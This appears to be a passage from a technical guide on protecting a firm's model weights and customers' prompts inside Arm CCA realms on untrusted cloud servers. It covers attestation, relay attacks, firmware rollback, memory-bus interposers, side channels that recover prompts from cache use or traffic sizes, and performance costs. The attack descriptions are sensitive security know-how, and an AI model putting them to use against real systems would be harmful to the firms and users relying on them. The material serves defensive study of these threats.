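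7. The loader reads the encrypted files through shared buffers, copies each piece to private memory, then checks and decrypts it. The host learns the size of the files and the order in which the loader reads them. If it alters a piece, the check fails and the loader stops.
8. The loader hashes the serving program, adds the hash to a REM and starts the program. The host sees the realm use processor time and exchange encrypted messages with customers. It can no longer influence which program runs.

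The loader has to check the certificate in step 2 as carefully as the key service checks the token. If the loader accepted a disk key from anyone, the host could supply its own key and its own encrypted program. The realm would still have the correct RIM, so a customer who checked only the RIM would send prompts to the host's program.

The host can stop the process at any step, which delays the service but reveals no secret. It can also start the same loader several times. Each copy would be a genuine realm and pass the checks, so the operator could run extra copies of the firm's service without being able to read them. A firm that charges per copy should have the key service limit how many keys it gives out.

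The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for model weights that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is built around a similar exchange. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the evidence covers a single-use challenge, a measurement of the program and a transport key. A key broker checks the evidence and encrypts the key to the weights so that only that program can decrypt it. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on AMD and Intel servers and on an Nvidia GPU, but it does not mention Arm. The public demonstration uses artificial evidence and a placeholder key, so its 91 passing checks test the protocol's logic but not any hardware.

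### Tying the token to the right connection

A genuine token can come from a machine other than the one at the end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different machines. Attackers can exploit this mismatch in two ways.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a machine whose attestation key they have stolen. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) points out that a stolen key from any machine in the world is enough. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft standard. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the user knows what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

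In a relay attack, the attacker passes on evidence from a genuine protected machine while controlling the connection the user relies on. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied seven ways to tie evidence to a TLS connection during its setup. They proved all seven insecure using ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. Their finding led to the publication of a vulnerability in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AMD and Intel servers, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

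The Cocos AI attack is difficult because, according to CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker first has to extract a temporary private key from the protected machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, with a well-designed binding, this takes a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because a key can also leak if the software that generates it uses poor random numbers. Some AMD processors, for instance, returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues' view seems safer for the firm, since its loader has to generate keys seconds after starting, when a new virtual machine may have collected little randomness.

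Sardar and colleagues advise developers to attest after the connection is set up, when both sides share secret keys that can go into the evidence. The loader does this in step 3. The verifier can also guard against diversion by comparing the instance ID with a list of the operator's servers. *TEE Anchor* proposes a more formal version, in which an organisation signs a statement that a machine belongs to it.

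### An approved program that leaks its own secrets

Suppose a programmer at the firm turned on detailed logging to find a bug and forgot to turn it off. The serving program now writes every prompt to an unencrypted file on the host's disk. The firm approved this version, so its hash is on the list and it still gets the disk key.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it behaves safely. Forough and colleagues note that the evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret the code's identity. A hash is enough to detect a substitution by the host, but the firm has to review the code to find its own mistakes. The review should cover every route by which data can leave the realm, including logs, error reports, crash dumps and monitoring tools.

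A second layer can limit the damage if an attacker takes over a protected service. In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a 2026 presentation, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, describes a "Virtual Data Diode" that controls which network connections the service can make. It aims to stop data from leaving even after such an attack. The customer can verify its rules through attestation. However, the design includes an attested hypervisor, so a tenant who relies on it would apparently have to trust some of the operator's software again.

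### Old firmware with a known flaw

TF-RMM version 0.9.0 fixed the copying mistake that leaked a realm's timer to the host. Version 0.8.0 still has a valid signature, so a verifier that checks only the signer would accept it.

The firm should therefore approve exact firmware hashes and remove the old hash when a fix appears. It should not rely on version numbers, because Frost and colleagues make them optional in the token, while the hash and signer are mandatory. The firm should also approve the new hash before the operator updates its servers. Otherwise, the realms cannot get their key after a restart.

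Removing a hash doesn't affect a realm that already has the key. The firm can make running realms attest again every few hours and shut out any that fail, but a realm on flawed firmware may have leaked the key by then. After finding a serious flaw, the firm should encrypt its files with a new key. It cannot take back the copies the host already has, so a leaked key would still open those.

Some servers can update the RMM without restarting. The reported measurement then combines the original firmware and every update since, so it no longer matches the hash of any single file. The verifier has to recompute the value from a log of updates.

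A flaw in the RMM could also expose the realm attestation key. If the server kept the same key after the firmware update, a thief could still sign false realm parts that match the platform part for the updated firmware. The firm should ask whether the server generates a new key when its firmware changes.

### Storage from an earlier date

A realm's storage is open to the same kind of rollback as OP-TEE's. If the host restores files from before the firm fixed a security hole, they still decrypt because the disk key hasn't changed, and the RIM is still correct because the loader hasn't changed. The realm then runs the vulnerable program, which the host can attack over the network.

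A simple solution for the program and weights is for the key service to send the hash of the current files with the disk key, and for the loader to reject files that don't match it. Using a new disk key for each release also works, provided the service stops giving out the old ones.

Data that the realm changes, such as saved conversations or a count of a customer's requests, is harder to protect because the firm cannot list the correct hash in advance. The realm could report a hash or a counter to the key service after each important change, then check its saved data against the last reported value when it restarts. That delays each change, and the realm can't save anything safely while its connection to the key service is down. Many firms would accept losing a few minutes of conversations, but not letting a customer reset a spending limit by colluding with the operator.

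A realm cannot easily derive a storage key on its own. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP let a developer attach identity information to a protected program, which the machine can use to derive a storage key for that program. Islet's *Realm metadata* notes that neither version 1.0 of Arm's security model nor the RMM specification describes an equivalent. A locally derived key would not help the realm detect old files either, but it would let the realm restart without contacting the key service. For now, the key service has to be available whenever a realm starts.

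### Secret code and customers who want to inspect it

The firm's customers can also request a token. It contains the RIM, which they can match to the public loader, and the REM with the serving program's hash. But they have never seen that program, so they can't tell from its hash whether the program keeps their prompts.

Attestation lets customers check that a firm still runs the version a private auditor reviewed, which an ordinary audit cannot show. The auditor would build the program, calculate its hash and sign a statement that this version does not store or forward prompts. A customer could then check that the REM in the token matches the statement. The customer still has to trust the auditor, and the firm has to pay for another review with each update.

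The firm could also split the program. A small public part would decrypt prompts, encrypt replies and control all access to the network and disks. The secret part would run the model and communicate only with the public part. Customers could read the public code and confirm that it sends replies only to the person who asked. The planes feature, which divides a realm into isolated parts, might be suitable for separating the two.

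Even then, the secret part could hide information from one customer's prompt in its reply to another customer, who might work for the firm. The public part could prevent this by restarting the secret part between customers, but this would make the service much slower, because serving programs are fast partly because they process many customers' requests together. Without the restarts, a split slows the service little and rules out the simplest forms of logging, but it doesn't guarantee against deliberate leaks by the firm. Customers with very sensitive prompts may still prefer a provider that publishes all of its code.

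### When the operator vouches for its own chip

Every check described so far depends on the platform attestation key. A signature from this key is convincing only if no copy of the key exists outside a genuine chip. Someone has to create the key, or the secret it is derived from, and confirm to verifiers that it belongs to a real server. Frost and colleagues leave the method to the platform's builder.

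If the cloud operator designs the chip or installs its keys, it could keep a copy of a key and write an ordinary program that imitates a realm. The program would sign a platform part containing the approved firmware hashes and the secured state, generate a realm attestation key, and use it to sign a realm part containing the firm's RIM and challenge. All the signatures would be valid, so the firm's key service would send the disk key to a program whose memory the operator can read. Pogorelec notes the same limit for stolen keys, since a valid signature does not show whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted.

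The same company would then be both the host and the guarantor of the hardware, as Huawei would be if it rented out its own Kunpeng servers. Supporters of confidential computing have three replies to this objection.

One option is to use an independent verifier. *How Fujitsu implemented confidential computing on FUJITSU-MONAKA with Arm CCA* (Meunier, 2025) describes Fujitsu's work on Veraison, an open-source project for checking attestation evidence, and on CoSERV, a protocol that Fujitsu is helping to standardise with Arm. A firm that runs its own verifier need not trust the operator's report of the result. This is an improvement over a service such as Azure's. In Russinovich's diagram of that service, Microsoft's attestation service checks the evidence and Microsoft's key store then releases the secrets. But even an independent verifier gets the platform's public key from the chip's maker,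 so if the maker has copied the private key, the verifier will approve evidence forged with the copy.

Another reply is open firmware. Anyone can read TF-RMM's source code, and Vafeiadi Bila reports that Arm has verified the RMM specification with HOL4, a proof checker. If the operator uses the public code and others can reproduce its build exactly, the firm can match the hash in the token to source code that outsiders have examined. That makes it hard to hide a back door in the approved firmware. A matching hash does not prove that the server is running this firmware, because the operator's own hardware reports the hash.

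The remaining defense is a public log. Microsoft's Signing Transparency service records approved software in a ledger designed to be impossible to alter, and issues a receipt for each entry. Customers and auditors can see every version. If the firm accepted only firmware from such a log, an operator could not secretly sign a special monitor for one tenant, because it would have to publish the monitor's hash where others might ask about it. An operator could still get around the log with a forged token that lists the hash of ordinary firmware already in it.

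These measures are still useful because together they prevent most deception by software and leave the operator with one main method, misusing an attestation key. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor can't do that, and neither can an administrator with an ordinary login, as long as the operator keeps the keys away from the staff who run its servers. The firm is then protected from most of the operator's employees, but not from a decision by the operator itself to misuse a key.

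The firm would be better off if the chip maker and the cloud company were separate. If a small cloud company rented out servers with Fujitsu's processors, for example, forging a token would require both companies' help or a successful theft. The firm would still depend on Fujitsu. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) raises this problem for European users, who must trust chip manufacturers outside Europe and their suppliers. *TEE Anchor*'s signed statements don't help here either, because an operator that would forge a token would also sign a false statement about its own machine.

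Who makes the chips matters most when a government demands access. One order to an operator that makes its own chips could cover both the server and the attestation keys. If another company makes the chips, the government would need both companies to cooperate, and they may be in different countries.

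## What the host can still learn: physical access and side channels

The firm's realm prevents the hypervisor from accessing page 5,000. But the operator's technicians have physical access to the memory module that holds the page, and every message to or from the realm passes through the host. The operator can therefore attach equipment to the memory chips, or infer what the realm is doing from side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing and cache use.

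An attacker who can read memory and get past any encryption obtains the data itself, while a side channel gives only clues, such as one prompt taking 40 milliseconds longer than another. Recovering anything useful from these clues usually requires many observations and a statistical model. Only hardware can protect the memory chips, but the firm can reduce many side-channel leaks by changing its own software.

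### Data in the memory chips

The processor and the SMMU perform the granule protection check, so it applies only to requests that pass through them. A technician who removes a memory module, or puts a probe between the module and its socket, bypasses the check.

Arm's system architecture for RME (2025) therefore also requires encryption for realm, secure and root memory, and makes it optional for normal memory. A hardware block called the memory protection engine encrypts data before it leaves the chip. The engine keeps its keys in registers that lose their contents when the system resets, so a technician who chills a memory module, cuts the power and reads the module elsewhere gets encrypted data whose key no longer exists. Hsu (2022), in *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, describes the encryption as mainly a defence against such reboot attacks.

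The encryption also has to depend on the address, so that an attacker cannot find repeated values by comparing parts of memory. Arm gives the example of a 128-bit block, which would hold eight of the firm's 16-bit weights. The same eight weights produce different encrypted data on page 5,000 and page 5,001.

Some of the most sensitive data never reaches the memory modules. Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* assumes that the monitor's code and data stay in on-chip memory, where a probe on the memory wires cannot reach them. In its security model for CCA, Arm (2021) sets the same rule for the HES, the protected component that signs the platform part of the attestation token. The RMM is larger, and Arm expects it to use external memory for code and data, with at least as much protection as any realm gets.

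### Separate encryption for each realm

With the minimum encryption, all realms share one key, which Huang and colleagues call a noteworthy limitation. Arm addresses this with an optional feature, memory encryption contexts (MEC), which gives each realm its own key or its own variation of a shared one. Each memory access carries a number that identifies the realm's context, and the memory protection engine uses it to choose the right encryption. Arm recommends at least 12 bits for this number on cloud servers, enough for 4,096 contexts.

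Stage 2 translation tables already keep realms apart, so MEC matters mostly when that separation fails. Suppose a bug in the RMM mapped page 5,000 into another tenant's realm. That tenant could read the firm's program if the realms shared a key, but with separate contexts the processor would decrypt the page with the wrong key and return nonsense.

MEC also limits what an attacker can do with recorded data. An operator could record the encrypted contents of page 5,000, wait until the firm's realm had shut down and the page belonged to a realm the operator controlled, and write the recording back. The RMM's wipe of the page would not help, because the operator would restore the data from the recording. If both realms used the same key, the operator's realm could read the firm's program in plaintext. Separate contexts prevent this, as long as the operator's realm does not inherit the firm's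 old context.

Linux developers are adding support for the feature. An Ubuntu bug report lists patches that let Nvidia's Vera processors host realms, and one patch handles the context numbers.

### Integrity and replay

Encryption hides data but does not necessarily reveal tampering. Integrity protection detects changed data, but an attacker can still replay an old copy that was valid when the processor wrote it. To detect a replay, the hardware must also check the data's freshness, meaning that it is the latest version.

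Arm requires some of these protections and leaves the rest to the chip's designer:

| Protection | What it prevents | Status in CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encryption for each world | Reading realm data directly from a module | Required |
| Encryption that depends on the address | Matching or moving encrypted data between addresses | Required |
| New keys after each system reset | Reading data left over from before a reset | Required |
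| Separate encryption for each realm | Replaying one realm's data into another | Optional |
| Integrity protection | Changing data without detection | Optional |
| Freshness over time | Restoring old data, or recognising a value that repeats at one address | Optional |

Even on a chip without integrity protection, an attacker would find it difficult to control the effect of tampering with memory. Arm requires such a chip to use a form of encryption in which a change to any bit scrambles the whole block. Flipping one bit in the firm's weights would turn eight of them into random numbers, and flipping one in the program would probably crash it. This scrambling makes it hard to insert an instruction that sends prompts elsewhere. Arm still warns that realms and the RMM may be open to memory corruption, including Rowhammer, in which software flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of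 memory.

The lack of freshness also weakens confidentiality. Without it, according to Arm's security model, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a block's ciphertext change from A to B and back to A knows that the original value has returned, even without the key.

On AMD servers, attacks have exploited patterns like this using only software, because the hypervisor could read a protected machine's encrypted memory. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) attacked SEV-SNP by comparing a victim's encrypted data with the encryption of data the attacker had chosen, and obtained kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted data. Arm's granule protection check stops the hypervisor from reading realm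 memory even in encrypted form, so an attacker needs equipment on the memory wires instead.

Arm's minimum protection does not cover that case. The security model describes it as meant for deployments "where physical attack on host hardware is deemed out of scope". Hsu likewise notes that defending against memory probing and replay requires additional hardware. Chip designers have a reason to leave that hardware out. Arm says that the stronger protections all affect performance, and that integrity and freshness protection also takes up memory.

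*Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) reports that Microsoft's new Arm processor encrypts memory by default with "negligible performance impact". The announcement does not mention integrity or replay protection, but the platform part of the attestation token can list these properties. Arm requires any memory protection listed there to be permanent and to apply to every memory controller in the system, so a firm's key service could use the token to refuse servers without these protections.

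### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that attacking the wires between a processor and its memory costs less than many cloud customers had assumed. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks used interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its socket. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of these boards at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Research team | What the interposer does | Systems attacked | Cost |
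|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Redirects memory accesses | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

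WireTap exploited repeated encrypted values. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted data to plaintext. This works only for data with few possible values, but cryptographic programs handle a lot of such data while they calculate with a key, so an observer can gradually work out the key.

Battering RAM actively interferes with memory. According to Intel, the attack's interposer maps two addresses to the same memory location, which let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros.

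TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it did not help here because the interposer reads the data directly from the memory wires.

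The stolen keys included attestation keys, according to the timeline on Unmitigated Risk. A thief can use such a key to forge attestation evidence for an unprotected computer, so the danger extends beyond the machine that was attacked.

Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and TEE.fail did not change its position. Keysight's claim that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks is too broad, since the Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring the memory bus among the basic physical attacks in its scope. Tenants therefore have to check what their chip maker promises.

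### Whether these attacks would work on realms

None of the three demonstrations used an Arm processor. This is weak evidence that realms are safer, because researchers had few machines to test. Microsoft's announcement that its first production Cobalt 200 servers were running came three weeks after Intel's statement on TEE.fail.

Most of the conditions these attacks need would be present in a realm with only the minimum memory protection. The operator can reach the memory modules. The same value written to the same address encrypts the same way each time, which WireTap and TEE.fail need. The hardware does not have to detect old or redirected data, which an attack like Battering RAM needs, though separate encryption for each realm would block some ways of using it. The firm should therefore assume that a capable operator could adapt at least the recording attacks to such a server, although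 none of these studies demonstrated this.

Some of the firm's secrets would be more exposed than others. A dictionary is of little use against stored weights, because eight 16-bit weights have far too many possible combinations and the program doesn't change the weights. However, HyperTheft suggests that an attacker may be able to learn about weights from encrypted data in other ways. The disk key is a more obvious target, because it decrypts the files on the operator's disks and the loader performs many calculations with it.

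One advantage of CCA is that the HES keeps the platform attestation key in its own on-chip memory, so recording the memory bus should not expose it. The realm attestation key may be more vulnerable, because the RMM holds it and can use external memory. Arm allows the RMM to keep such data on the chip, but the firm would have to find out whether a given server does. The design in which the HES signs every request avoids this risk.

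A firm that considers the operator's technicians a threat should ask for servers with freshness and integrity protection as well as MEC. If none are available, the firm has to rely on the data centre's locks, cameras and staff rules, which the operator also controls. Giving each server a different disk key would limit the damage from one stolen key, but the firm would have to store a separately encrypted copy of its files for each server.

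### What the hypervisor can observe

An attacker who controls the hypervisor but has no physical access can still choose when the realm runs, on which core and alongside which other programs. The attacker can also interrupt the realm frequently and observe how long it ran and why it stopped.

**Caches.** The processor tags realm data in its caches so that the hypervisor can't read it, but the data still takes up space there. The hypervisor can fill part of a shared cache with its own data, let the realm run, and then time how long its own data takes to load. A slow load means something, probably the realm, used that part of the cache. This reveals where the realm's data was but not its contents.

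Inference creates a lot of noise for such an attacker. Cobalt 200 has 192 MB of shared cache, while the firm's weights take up 16 GB, about 83 times as much. The model reads nearly all its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) or batch of tokens, which keeps replacing the cache's contents. Smaller calculations before and after these reads may leave a clearer trace.

**Pages.** On some other designs, a host can follow a program's steps by repeatedly removing access to a page, waiting for the program to need it, and then restoring it. A realm resists this because its program can't continue past a page that the hypervisor has removed. The hypervisor can still see when a realm first uses an address with no memory behind it, and when the realm faults on a shared buffer. The firm can reduce the leak by having the realm access all its memory once at startup, before any prompts arrive.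 This delays startup but does not slow the service afterwards.

**Performance counters.** Processors count events such as cache misses to help engineers find slow code. Arm's system architecture treats these counters as a possible side channel. Software in the normal world may count a realm's events only if a separate control allows it. An operator may want to allow some of this counting to monitor its servers, but it must then report this to the realm's owner through attestation, so the owner can reject servers that reveal too much.

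Arm also requires that cache requests for realm memory be hidden from untrusted devices that share the processor's caches, because those requests could reveal the realm's access pattern.

**Power.** A processor's power use depends on the work it is doing and sometimes on the data. Cobalt 200 adjusts the voltage and frequency of each of its 132 cores separately, so detailed power readings might reveal something about a core that is running a realm. How much they reveal would depend on how precise they are and who can see them. A technician could also measure the power supply without software.

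CCA's threat model does not guarantee protection against all this. Arm's security model lists timing attacks as a threat, and Arm expects the RMM's developers to program defensively against side channels. Hsu's list of threats includes known side channels such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the work that processors do ahead of time. For some threats, Hsu says that software in the realm has the tools to protect itself. A tenant's program that lacks such protection may therefore leak information from a realm even if the hardware and firmware are correct.

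### Earlier attacks on Arm processors

Attacks on TrustZone show that such leaks can be serious. In *ARMageddon* (2016), Lipp, Gruss and colleagues used the caches of Arm phones to detect activity in the secure world from the normal world. In *Hardware-Backed Heist* (2019), Ryan recovered a complete 256-bit signing key from Qualcomm's TrustZone key store on a Nexus 5X phone. The attack worked because the signing code used the processor differently depending on the secret numbers it was handling.

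RME addresses the method used in CLKSCREW, an attack that changed voltage and frequency to cause errors in the secure world. RME requires that either only trusted firmware can write to the registers that control power, or the hardware rejects settings outside the system's specification. An operator could still disturb the power supply by hand. Arm recommends measures such as detectors for sudden voltage changes but sets no explicit requirements for this kind of attack.

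Researchers have had little hardware for similar experiments on realms. When Huang and colleagues compared TrustZone with CCA in 2024, no commercial device had CCA enabled, so they imitated it on an older board. A board without realm hardware can help estimate speed, but it is of little use for measuring how much a real server leaks. The phone attacks do not establish this either, because a server has more cores, larger caches and many programs running at once.

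### What side channels reveal about inference

Language models help an observer by performing the same sequence of calculations for every token and usually sending a reply while still generating it. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage from token-by-token generation as one of six open research problems.

The structure of a model can leak through the size and order of its calculations. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, monitored the caches of an Intel machine while it ran image-recognition networks. From the pattern of cache use, they inferred the dimensions of the matrices the program multiplied. For one network, VGG-16, this reduced the possible designs from more than a trillion to 16. The attack did not reveal the weights. A firm that uses a well-known design would lose little from such an attack, but one with a new design could lose a trade secret.

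Prompts can leak when the program looks up each token in the embedding table, which converts tokens to lists of numbers. If the firm's model uses 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, every token has its own 8 KB row, which fills two 4 KB pages. Anyone who could see which of these pages the program reads could work out the prompt.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (*I Know What You Said*, 2025) reconstructed text from language models running on ordinary computers, using the cache traces of these lookups. Their reconstructions had an average edit distance (a measure of the changes needed to turn one text into another) of 5.2% from the real output and 17.3% from the real input. The most precise cache attacks need memory shared between attacker and victim, which a realm's private memory rules out. A hypervisor would have to use noisier methods, so these figures are better treated as a warning than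 as an estimate of how accurately it could reconstruct text from a realm.

The firm can hide the lookup by having the program read the whole table, about 1 GB, every time and keep only the row it needs. If memory bandwidth limits the service, as it often does when a model writes a reply, this would add roughly 7% to the time per token. The program can handle many tokens in one pass over the table, so each customer's share of the added time falls when the service is busy. Programmers have to protect other steps that depend on secrets in the same way, including the final choice of each token, and check that the compiler has not removed the protection.

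Saved calculations create another leak. Serving programs often keep the results for the beginning of a prompt so they can answer faster when another prompt starts the same way. The operator could pose as a customer, send a guess and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found that seven providers shared saved results among all their users. The timing also gave them evidence about the structure of one of OpenAI's models. The firm can prevent leaks between customers by keeping each customer's saved results separate, but it must then repeat calculations for text that many customers send, such as a popular document.

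### The size and rhythm of network traffic

Network traffic is the easiest signal for the host to collect, because every message the realm sends passes through the host. Encryption hides the words in a message but usually not its length or the time it was sent. If the firm's program sends each token as soon as it is ready, the host sees a series of messages whose sizes reveal the number of letters in each token.

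In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to turn these lengths back into text. From encrypted traffic alone, they accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55%. The method works because replies often contain standard phrases, so the lengths rule out most alternatives.

Sending several tokens together makes the lengths less useful but still leaves patterns in the size and timing of messages. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used these patterns to identify the topics of prompts to 28 language models. They simulated a search for conversations about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, among 10,000 times as many unrelated ones. For many of the models, they found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, which might be enough for an operator acting under a government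 order.

These researchers needed only the encrypted traffic, so a realm would not have stopped them, although they did not attack realms. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping tokens and inserting extra messages as defenses. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

A stricter defence is to send messages of one size at fixed intervals. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the program sends a message every half second, each message carries about 25 tokens, and a reader waits up to half a second longer for a word. The program pads short messages to the fixed size. It also has to keep sending messages after the reply ends, perhaps until the next multiple of ten seconds, or the host could still learn the reply's length. Text is small, so the extra data adds little traffic, but customers who use the service for live speech might not accept the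 delay.

Even then, the host learns when each customer connects and roughly how much they use the service. Hiding this would require constant traffic from every customer, which few firms would pay for.

Renting a whole server removes other tenants who might watch the caches, but not the operator's hypervisor. It can even make the hypervisor's measurements cleaner, because fewer other programs disturb them. A firm with a limited budget should probably start with leaks through network traffic and customers' saved results, which attackers can exploit without special access to the processor.

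### Stopping or starving a realm

The operator can always stop a realm or cut off its network traffic. CCA does not try to prevent this, because the hypervisor could not share a machine among tenants if it had to run every realm on demand. Hsu's threat list does include a realm that tries to deny service to the hypervisor, and CCA is designed to let the operator take resources back from such a realm.

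Partial starvation is harder to recognise than a complete stop. An operator might give the realm half the processor time the customer paid for and blame heavy demand. Software in the realm can detect some of this by checking the processor's system counter, which keeps running while the realm is paused. According to Arm, only the monitor or another trusted component may change the registers that control this counter, so the hypervisor can't slow it to hide a pause. But the counter doesn't show whether the operator paused the realm on purpose.

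The firm can keep a second copy of the service with another operator and move customers there when the first copy slows down. Keeping the second copy running all the time roughly doubles the server bill, while starting it only when needed makes customers wait for 16 GB of weights to load. Both operators could then try to extract the firm's secrets, so the second server needs the same checks as the first.

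If an automatic recovery system restarts the service in an ordinary virtual machine whenever realms fail or run short, an operator can get the program by making realms fail. The key service prevents this by releasing the disk key only in exchange for a valid attestation token, even during an outage.

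## Running a model inside a realm: speed, memory and accelerators

Once the key service has released the disk key, the firm's realm can load its 16 GB of weights and start answering customers. Some of this takes longer than in an ordinary virtual machine, with some delays occurring only when the realm starts and others recurring with every token the model generates. A firm that restarts its service once a month can tolerate a slow start, but slow token generation delays every answer.

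### Costs while the model writes a reply

To write one token for one customer, the program reads nearly all the weights, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Nvidia's datasheet for Vera, its Arm server processor, lists a peak of 1.2 TB per second. At that rate, reading 16 GB of weights takes about 13 milliseconds, which allows at most 75 tokens per second. A real program would be somewhat slower, but it can serve several customers with each pass over the weights. Overhead from protection matters here only if it noticeably lengthens those 13 milliseconds.

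World switches make inference in a realm take slightly longer. When an interrupt arrives while an ordinary virtual machine is running, the processor switches straight to the hypervisor. In a realm, it switches first to the RMM, which may then have to involve the hypervisor through the monitor. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) names two timers, the hypervisor's and the realm's, as notable causes of these exits. Both timers keep running during computation, so they interrupt even a program that only does arithmetic.

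Suppose that each of the two timers interrupts a core 250 times per second, a common setting in Linux, and that each interruption takes 10,000 cycles, nearly twice as many as a simple hypervisor call took on TwinVisor's board. A 3 GHz core would then lose 5 million of its 3 billion cycles per second, or about 0.2%. The loss could be larger on a processor with many cores, because the program splits each calculation among them and waits for the slowest. If each interruption held up all 88 of Vera's cores and no two overlapped, the program would be stalled about 15% of the time. An ordinary virtual machine has some of this delay too, and the firm can configure its guest operating system to use fewer timer interrupts.

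Address translation should add little overhead to a realm compared with an ordinary virtual machine, because both use two stages of translation and the granule protection check applies to every tenant on the server. Huang and colleagues expect good caching to offset the slowdown from the check on real hardware. A realm could still run slower if the RMM mapped its memory in 4 KB pages while the hypervisor used 2 MB blocks for other tenants. The weights would then need about 3.9 million translations instead of about 7,600, and the processor can cache only a small number of them.

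Copying through shared buffers hardly matters for text, because a reply at 50 tokens per second amounts to a few hundred bytes per second. Linux calls the shared buffers bounce buffers, and the change in *arm64* (Price, 2024) forces realms to use them. Encrypting customers' traffic is not extra work, since the firm would do it on an ordinary server anyway.

Memory encryption could matter more, because every weight passes through the memory protection engine on its way to the processor. If encryption reduced usable bandwidth by 4%, Vera's limit would fall from 75 tokens per second to 72. Protection against tampering and replay could reduce bandwidth more than encryption does, since the hardware may have to read extra data to check each block. On a server that also encrypts normal memory, ordinary virtual machines have the same encryption slowdown, so comparing them with realms would not reveal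 it.

### Costs at start-up

Handing over the memory may take longest. Under version 1.0 of Arm's specification, the hypervisor gives the realm its 16 GB one 4 KB granule at a time. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 9.1 microseconds for the command that adds an empty granule, using a small Arm board that imitates CCA. At that rate, adding the firm's 3.9 million granules would take about 36 seconds.

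The same test counted 3,459 processor cycles per command. At 2 GHz, each command would take less than 2 microseconds, and processing all the granules would take about 7 seconds. This estimate is rough because the two figures are consistent only if the core ran at an unusually low speed. It also leaves out the separate command that moves each granule to the realm world. Version 2.0 of the specification should shorten the process considerably.

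The loader then reads and decrypts the weights. If the disk delivers 4 GB per second, reading takes 4 seconds. If one core can decrypt 2 GB per second, decryption takes 8 seconds, so the loader should spread the work over several cores. An ordinary virtual machine with an encrypted disk does the same work. The realm adds one more copy, from the bounce buffer to private memory, which takes less than 2 seconds at 10 GB per second.

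A start-up time of up to a minute is harmless for a service that runs for weeks, but it is a problem for a firm that starts extra copies whenever traffic rises, because the busy period may end before the new copy is ready. The firm could keep a spare realm loaded, but it would have to pay for the memory it occupies.

### Instruction counts from a simulator

The on-device study by Abdollahi and colleagues compared realms with ordinary virtual machines on the Fixed Virtual Platform, Arm's official simulator, because no hardware with CCA was available yet. The simulator executes instructions faithfully but does not model cache and memory speed, so the researchers counted instructions instead of measuring time.

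The researchers ran eight models, each in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. The smallest was a 9 MB image classifier, and the largest was TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters that took up about 1.2 GB. For each set-up, they started five virtual machines and ran the model five times in each.

Running a model in a realm took 17% to 22% more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. TinyLlama, for example, took 97.4 billion instructions in a realm and 81.9 billion in a virtual machine. Reading the question took 44% more instructions and writing the answer took 75% more, but these two steps together used fewer than 3 million.

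The researchers also traced where the extra instructions came from, using a single run of MobileNet, a small image-recognition model:

| Software | Ordinary virtual machine (millions of instructions) | Realm (millions of instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's program | 240.2 | 240.1 |
| Guest operating system | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Hypervisor | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| RMM | 0 | 41.2 |
| Monitor | 0 | 5.1 |

The RMM accounts for about 41 of the 49 million extra instructions, while the model's program did the same work in both cases. So the overhead depends much more on how often something interrupts the realm than on what the model calculates.

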